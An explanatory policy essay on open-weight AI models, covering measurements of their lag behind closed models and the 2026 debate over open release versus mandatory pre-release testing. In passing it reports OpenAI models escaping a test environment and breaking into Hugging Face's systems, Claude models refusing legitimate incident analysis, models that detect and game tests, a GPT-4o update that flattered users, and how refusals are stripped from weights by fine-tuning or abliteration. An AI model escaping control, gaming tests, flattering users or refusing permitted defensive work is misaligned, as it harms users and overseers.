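# How the release of capable open-weight AI models changes debate over restricting or controlling AI

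## Open-weight models and how far they trail closed ones

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and others use it through an app or a paid connection. The most capable models at any given time, known as the frontier, have so far been closed, and most have come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2025 and 2026, open-weight models, the best of them Chinese, closed the gap with the frontier to a matter of months. Many ways of restricting AI depend on someone controlling access to the model, so the release of capable models whose access nobody controls has reopened arguments about bans, export rules, testing before release and slowing development.

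### Weights, and what people can do with them

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict text and eventually write it, and that they hold much of what the model has learned. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a copy of these weights, while someone who uses GPT or Claude through an app only sends text to a company's servers and receives text back.

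In the summer of 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on their own servers, so none of their test questions went through Z.ai. A hospital can do the same with records that may not leave the building, and a university can study how the model works inside. Holding the weights also matters to businesses because no provider can then change or discontinue the model, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, points out.

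A large open-weight model is free to download but costs money to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the precision CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. In practice, people need to own or rent data-centre hardware to run such a model, and everyone else has to wait for smaller models to improve. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

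Most open-weight models are not open-source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and at least a good account of the training data, which the best-known releases leave out. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that outsiders "might not know what's in there". Standards groups still disagree about how much a developer must disclose to call a model open-source. Epoch AI's database sorts open-weight models by licence into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial releases, but people who ignore the licence can still run the model.

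Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples than the original training needed. A company might do it to teach a model the vocabulary of its trade, and a criminal might do it to stop the model refusing requests. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This doesn't require the strong model's weights, so keeping a model closed does not fully protect it. Closed developers object when rivals distil their models without permission.

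### Why a release is permanent

If a developer discovers that its closed model gives useful help to people who break into computer networks, it can search its logs for the accounts involved and close them, put a filter in front of the model, retrain it to refuse, or withdraw it. If the developer had published the weights, these measures would affect only customers of its own service. Copies elsewhere would keep running, and a corrected version would help only where people chose to install it.

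AISI describes these options as permanently lost after release, and the developers of open models do not seriously dispute this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote with the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, calls release "one-directional". A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. The framework also concedes that after release the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. These statements are more persuasive from Z.ai than they would be from a closed competitor, because Z.ai publishes its own best models.

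Some use of open models can still be monitored. Few customers own the hardware to run the largest ones, so many will use them through a hosting company, which could keep logs and ban accounts if it wished. But nobody can oversee all use from one place. The hardware requirements also limit who can misuse the largest models on their own machines, and Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

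Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training remains in the released weights, but it offers only weak protection. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined a task, and the evaluators overcame this by repeating the request a few times. Anyone who has the weights can also use stronger methods, such as fine-tuning or "abliteration", which edits refusal out of a model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally eroded a model's safety training.

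### How researchers measure the lag

Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so it matters a lot how soon one can do what the best closed models do now. Researchers call this delay the lag, measured from when a closed model reaches some level of capability to when an open-weight model matches it.

The most quoted estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap in index scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

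Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On the scores alone, K2.6 arrived about five months after closed models had passed its level. But Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap Epoch is trying to measure. Epoch therefore resamples the benchmark results at random many times, recomputes the index each time, and compares the open model with the closed one within each sample. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up.

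That standard is lenient. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, put the average gap at three months, or about 7 points, for the period since January 2023. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over only five months. Choosing between two defensible tests also changes the estimate by more than that one-month difference. Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap is probably larger than its figure. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Companies with closed models also sometimes hold back their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

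When the frontier moves quickly, a model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker than the leader. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a similar method to a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

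### The lag on cyber tasks

Averages over many skills are of limited use to someone worried about one skill. AISI measures models' skill at attacking computer systems and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

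The lower end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper end comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than the headline estimate suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was never at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker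 evidence because it has few of them and because a stalled attack doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long task.

AISI warns that the result can't be extended to other abilities, such as biology, or used to predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier as it stood in February, before those jumps.

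### Why one average hides so much

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on several kinds of work and judged it equal overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind. On cyber tasks, CAISI agreed with AISI's short-task result and rated the model level with Opus 4.6, four months behind. Individual scores varied much more than these ratings. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

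| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

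The first two rows show little gap because every model scores near the top, so those tests can no longer separate them. PortBench is private, so developers cannot have tuned their models to it, and GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as well as the closed models there. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI built itself. Tuning to public tests cannot fully explain why the gap varies, because ExploitBench is public and also shows a large gap. Open models seem to fall behind most on long and difficult work, which is also where the newest closed models have improved most.

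Later measurements give longer lags on the whole. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag on cyber capability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. It used a separate index it had built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). In September it had found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. A Lyptus Research study using 291 offensive cyber tasks, reported by The Decoder, had found a lag of 5.7 months.

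Evidence from real software is less exact. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, collects public evidence of AI systems finding flaws in such software and proving that the flaws are real. By October 2025, AI agents had done both without human intervention, and open-weight models followed within months. The survey dates an ability from its first public demonstration, but an open model may have had it for months before anyone tried.

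In some kinds of work, the lag can disappear. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares models on defensive work that ends with writing a rule to detect an attack. At every stage, the best open and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and different models led different stages. The results can also depend heavily on how the work is scored. In the first stage, the median open model beat the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's own scoring, but lost by 0.63 to 0.70 under the paper's revised scoring.

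A claim that open models are "four months behind" needs to specify the skill, the date and the test. For cyber work alone, careful studies from a single year support anything from near parity to a lag of about seven months. Four to seven months is a fair summary of the benchmark evidence for 2026, though there is a real chance that it understates the lag on the hardest tasks. The lag also does not show when real-world effects will follow. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three delays: the lag between releases, the time attackers take to switch to a new model, and the time before an attack or a defence is actually in use. Nobody has measured the last two nearly as well as the first.

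### The releases that moved the debate

Meta's Llama, released in 2023, weakened the assumption that only companies able to train a large language model would decide who could use one. It did not yet challenge the belief that free models would be much worse than closed ones. The largest version of Llama 2, released that July, scores 113 on Epoch's index, while GPT-4 had reached 126 in March. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a benchmark of unusual programming tasks, found that more than a year passed before Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4.

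DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed o1-preview, the first reasoning model, a kind that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 weakened the assumptions that a new American method would stay out of reach for long and that only developers with the largest computing budgets could reproduce it. Epoch AI estimates that training the May 2025 version of R1 took about a fifth as much computation as training GPT-4, which was two years old by then. How much R1 mattered in practice is open to dispute. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely too strong, but R1 did influence opinion before it affected many workplaces.

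OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, under a licence that Epoch classes as unrestricted. The release made it harder to divide developers into open and closed camps, because the leading American company had been seen as firmly closed. OpenAI still kept its best model, GPT-5, closed when it released it two days later. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, and the larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8.

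The release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 challenged the assumption that only closed developers would have skills of concern to security agencies for most of a year. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of such skills. GLM-5.2's developer, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, gave its model away. Evaluators from two governments found that it matched the best closed models of February on at least some cyber tests, but it remained well short of Mythos Preview.

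Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5. The release weakened the assumption that a company with a model this close to the best would keep the weights private and sell access. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked computing power, and publishing the weights let other companies serve users it could not. By late August, Cloutier and colleagues counted K3 and GLM-5.3 as open models that could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

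Government evaluators found K3 weaker at cyber work than Moonshot's figures might suggest. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control over what the attacked program executes, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for the weakness. In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so attacking it is much easier than breaking into a well-guarded company. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small,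 weakly defended business networks by itself, once somebody directs it and gives it a foothold.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is short enough to change the position of anyone who wants to restrict AI. A government can tell a company to test, delay or withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, and for a few months that may settle who can use it. Once a near equal is free to download, it is unclear what anyone can still control. The lag is separate from marginal risk, which is how much harm an open-weight release adds to what people could already do.

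## The case for open release

A developer cannot take back a published model, so advocates of open release have to show that the benefits justify a permanent loss of control. Their best-known attempt is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and organisations, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, addressed to American policymakers on 24 July 2026. The first signatories included Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days after the letter, as Willison (2026) records in *Open letters about AI development*.

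The letter appeared a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Because the signatories defend open weights in general, they don't have to vouch for a Chinese developer.

### Access and competition

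Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced open model without paying to train one. They can also use a cheap specialised model for routine work and save frontier models for problems that need them. The letter's signatories therefore expect American leadership to depend more on getting AI into factories, hospitals and classrooms than on owning the best model.

American companies already use open models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November 2026 congressional report that drew on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes). American models cost up to 30 times more per token. OpenRouter's customers tend to shop around, so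 60% is probably too high for the economy as a whole, although it also omits models that companies run on their own machines. The congressional report did not calculate what it costs a company to host a model itself.

Open weights lower prices because many companies can sell the same model. Anyone with enough servers can offer GLM-5.2, whereas only Anthropic and the hosts it licenses can offer Claude. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The letter's signatories expect similar competition in chips, cloud services and applications. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that a few dominant closed providers could capture their regulators and get rules that keep newcomers out.

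If prices fall to the cost of computing, though, it is unclear who pays to train the next model. Brookings concedes that investors have put far less money into open developers than into OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that open developers can sell hosting, customised models and agents, and that Linux and Android became the basis of very profitable products, though it calls that analogy imperfect. Thousands of contributors can each pay for a small part of Linux, while a single developer has to pay for a whole training run before it can release anything. The Manhattan Institute proposes to deal with this through a bargain with American AI companies, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. They would get it if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent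 risk evaluation.

Startups made the competition argument two days before the larger companies did. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department, asking them not to cut American developers off from foreign open-weight models. The startup investor Y Combinator is one of the association's founders and largest funders, along with Proton, Replit and Yelp, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The association warned that losing access would "function as a tax on intelligence", because American startups would pay more while their foreign competitors could still use all the models.

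The association supported this with a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports that nearly half of the companies that answered ran most of their live operations on open-weight models, mainly through American hosts or on their own hardware. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports a weaker result from the same letter, that nearly half used open-weight models to power their products. The association produced the figure itself, nobody has independently verified it, and neither account gives the number of founders who answered. The survey is decent evidence that open models are common among new software companies, but we can't infer much from it about anyone else.

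Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted that a ban on Chinese models would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die", The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports. This is hard to believe, because most of them could switch to an American open model or pay for a closed one, though they would probably end up with higher bills or a weaker product. In July the strongest Western open-weight model, Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, still trailed the best Chinese ones.

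### Control over the model and the data

A company may test a model on hundreds of its own cases before trusting it to sort documents. If the provider then updates the model, the answers can change in tone or structure, and the company has to test everything again. With downloaded weights, the company decides when to switch, as Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* explains. It can also train the model further. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb said closed models gave it "limited flexibility", according to Uren.

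Another argument for open release is control over data. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. OpenAI could comply because it had stored the conversations on its servers. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* connects this case with an argument by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that customers of closed models reveal business knowledge through their questions and corrections, on top of the money they pay.

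A customer has to run the model itself to avoid both problems completely. A company that rents an open model from a host still sends its data to someone else's servers, although it can change hosts without changing models. A company that runs its own model takes on work that a closed provider would otherwise do. DoorDash, for instance, treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the model files for alterations and uses several overlapping safeguards. A small firm without a security team might be better off with a closed service.

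Running the largest open models also takes expensive data-centre hardware. The Atlantic Council responds that few organisations need a model that knows everything. A logistics firm can fine-tune a smaller model on its own records, and the Council expects that model to outperform a hosted general-purpose model at the firm's work. That seems plausible for sorting invoices but less likely for long programming jobs, where even the largest open models fall well short of the closed ones. Small models can also run inside a device, an advantage no cloud service can match. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that can't wait even tens of milliseconds for a distant server.

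### Sovereignty

Governments share these concerns. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford memo, describes control over how people build and use AI within a country's borders as a once niche concern that many countries now share. A country that relies on a foreign closed model can lose it overnight if the provider or the provider's government cuts off access. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in India's Hindustan Times, treats this risk as a main reason to want open weights. An American provider may also have to disclose a foreign customer's data under the US CLOUD Act, even if the servers are outside the United States.

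Few countries have a developer that can train a frontier model, so some have built on open models from abroad. In March 2026, Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Geniac also funded a model that the Japanese laboratory Abeja built on Alibaba's Qwen. The developers of Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, used Qwen too. These examples come from Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

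Rakuten can train DeepSeek's model on more Japanese text, run it in Japan and keep it running whatever DeepSeek later decides. It would need OpenAI's agreement to do the same with GPT-5. Still, it is awkward for a national project when people learn from a configuration file that a Chinese company made the underlying model.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, questions whether free weights bring independence. It compares them with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia. The weights are almost free, but they are useless without other components that cost much more, and a country may come to depend on China for those. The best reply is that the other components don't have to come from China. Rakuten could run a Chinese model on American chips in a Japanese data centre. But a poorer country that accepts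 a complete package from one supplier has much less freedom.

Open weights don't guarantee access to future versions. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their models, including by barring public release of the most advanced ones. Beijing has since announced draft export controls. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the most sensitive models to stay inside China. Japan and Singapore would keep what they had already downloaded, which is more than a customer keeps when a closed provider cuts it off. But models become outdated quickly, so open weights give a country time to find another supplier without ensuring that it will keep up.

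### Safety through openness

The signatories of the 24 July letter accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. The largest gap in their case is that they never say how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should keep it closed.

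Supporters of open release argue partly that it lets more people look for faults. Outsiders may be unable to detect a failure in a closed model, whereas anyone can test an open one, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that if America banned foreign open models, Americans would be unable to study them while everyone else still could. A ban could exempt government evaluators, but private companies and universities, which do much of the testing, would still lose access.

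The signatories also argue that defenders need tools comparable to those that attackers use. An incident in July 2026 supports their argument. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's staff first turned to Claude Opus and Claude Fable to investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The staff then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened.

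Closed providers could instead give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview to selected partners. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had been one of those partners. A hospital in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply, and a private company would be deciding who counts as a defender. The case for having some capable open model available is therefore strong. It doesn't automatically extend to every more capable model, because attackers can download the same files. An Nvidia vice-president told Axios (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026) that open development "produces stronger defense", but Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, and only evidence about attackers and defenders can settle whether the claim is true.

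The signatories' last safety argument concerns single points of failure. If most of the economy relies on a few closed models, one breach or undetected fault can affect a huge number of users at once. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also warns that top-down control of AI could help a government interfere with access to information. Both dangers are real, but open weights can't remove the technical one if everybody builds on the same few models. A fault in Qwen could carry over into both Abeja's model and Sea-Lion, and each team would have to fix its own copy. Central control is also useful in an emergency, because a closed provider can stop a dangerous use for all its users at once.

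### Are weights like software or encryption?

The signatories begin with the history of open-source software, which is a good economic comparison for open-weight models. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Linux runs on over 96% of the top million servers and on all of the 500 fastest supercomputers. The Open Source Initiative cites research estimating that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. Closed AI developers also depend on open-source tools to train their models.

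The comparison with open-source software is weaker on safety. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and change it, but nobody can read through a model's weights and find the number that makes it help a criminal. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) notes that the missing training data and code make open-weight models even more opaque. Researchers can test the model and study its internal workings, but they may miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

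Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in how faults get fixed. Linux's developers, like the developers of an open-weight model, can't update every copy from one place, and plenty of old servers run with known flaws. But a flaw in Linux usually hurts the person running it, so that person has a reason to install the fix. When a model will help with an attack, the victim is someone else, and the attacker has a reason to keep the unsafe version. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. OpenAI had delayed that release for extra safety testing.

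A model's origins are also hard to trace. A company can check a file's digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the file since its release, but the fingerprint doesn't show which models the publisher started from. The model on someone's laptop may be a compressed copy of a model distilled from a larger one, and the Atlantic Council says that no one tracks this lineage. Thinking Machines has disclosed that it used Kimi K2.5 in some of Inkling's training, but other developers may disclose less.

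The software analogy is easier to defend in a narrower form. Openness lets many people find faults in a model and lets responsible users protect themselves, though it cannot make irresponsible users do the same. This makes a much stronger case for publishing ordinary models, whose faults mostly hurt their own users, than for publishing models with dangerous capabilities.

Schnapper-Casteras compares open-weight models to encryption, which keeps messages and payments secret. In the 1990s the US government required licences to export strong encryption, partly because it feared that foreign enemies and criminals would use it to hide their communications. It had relaxed most of these rules by 2000. Schnapper-Casteras sees a familiar cycle in which officials notice a misuse, treat the technology itself as the threat and turn to a ban too early. The parallel works well for enforcement, because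 people could copy encryption software across borders just as they now copy weights, and the restrictions mainly burdened those who obeyed them. It is weaker on harm, because encryption could hide a criminal's plans but could not carry out an attack, whereas Kimi K3 can attack a weakly defended network. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore better evidence of how well a ban on weights would work than of how dangerous the weights are.

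### Regulating conduct

The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, which they would leave to targeted legal and commercial measures. The Hindustan Times points out that OpenAI signed even though it has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in violation of OpenAI's terms.

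Schnapper-Casteras's general principle for such cases is that the law should regulate "conduct, not code". The government could prosecute people who steal trade secrets or use fraudulent accounts to collect a model's outputs. It could keep advanced chips from prohibited buyers and refuse to buy particular models for its own use. A ban based on where a model came from would raise questions that have no good answers, such as whether it covered a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a version of that model hosted in Europe.

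The weakness of this principle is that punishment usually comes after the harm and requires someone to punish. An attacker who runs a model on private hardware leaves no logs with the developer, and may live in a country that won't cooperate. A download ban would be similarly hard to enforce against such a person, a point the Little Tech Association makes in its letter, according to Exame. Because copying weights across borders takes almost no effort, the association wants the government to concentrate on measures it can observe and enforce.

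This is a strong argument against trying to restrict a model after release, but a much weaker one against checking it beforehand, while the developer still holds the only copy. The association does not rule out such checks. It wants American developers to be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. But the government can hardly show this about a model that nobody outside the developer has tested.

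## The case for testing powerful models before their weights are released

Many researchers, and some companies that publish weights themselves, consider most open releases harmless and useful. They want testing before release only for the few models near the frontier.

### Why the tests have to come first

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

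The permanence of a release matters more because nobody can monitor all the users of a downloaded model, and those users can leave out its filters and train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. So the developer has to find any dangerous ability before publication, because it can do little about it after that.

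This is a good reason for developers to look for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show how dangerous any particular model is. It also assumes that tests can find those abilities, which is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

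Testing a model only as released can miss a lot, because an attacker will change the model before using it. Few developers of open models run suitable tests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed criteria for evaluating open weights, and most met none.

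### Anthropic's statement of 27 July

The best-known supporter of mandatory testing is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In late July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some people, including the former White House AI czar David Sacks, accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Amodei replied in an Anthropic statement on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

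His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He regards China as the most capable such threat, though not the only one. The danger he describes does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

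Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects, whichever country they come from. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would not help, because people planning such attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

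Anthropic supports three measures instead. One is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. China makes few advanced chips of its own, and more computing power generally produces a better model, so Amodei expects these restrictions to keep Chinese developers behind. Another is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computation than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for a shortage of chips. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them.

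The remaining measure is mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Amodei wants the tests to cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and says they should determine whether open models are riskier. He also allows for technical fixes, such as training a model in modules, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have recently researched. A developer could withhold the dangerous modules and publish the rest, though Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

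Amodei sees something close to a consensus on testing. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had called for mandatory tests of cutting-edge models a week earlier, and an American testing framework followed in August. There is much less agreement about the other measures. Critics reply that cutting off chip sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

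Only the testing requirement deals directly with the publication of weights, but the other measures would affect open models too. The companies that publish the best open models are Chinese and need chips, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that the government had evidence that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Amodei's denial that he wants a ban is consistent with everything else in the statement, but if his policies worked as he intends, open models would probably be weaker.

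### Whether access helps attackers or defenders more

Amodei agreed with the open letter of 24 July on access, customer control and, for at least some uses, competition. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic called the opposite "at least as likely" in its statement and gave biology as the example.

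Suppose a model could help someone turn widely available materials into a virus that could cause a pandemic. The attacker would need to succeed only once, and the virus would then spread by itself. The defenders would have to identify it, develop and test a vaccine, and manufacture and deliver an enormous number of doses. Amodei compares this response with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, and says that it would take several years in the best case. If the defenders have the same model, it may help them design the vaccine sooner, but it cannot do much to speed up manufacturing and delivery.

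Defence is faster in software, where a programmer can sometimes fix a flaw within hours and offer the fix to everyone, even if many people are slow to install it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) still thinks attackers have the easier job, because they need only one successful attack, while defenders must guard every route and AI tools are still too unreliable to trust in their most important systems. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in is evidence on the other side, though it is a single case.

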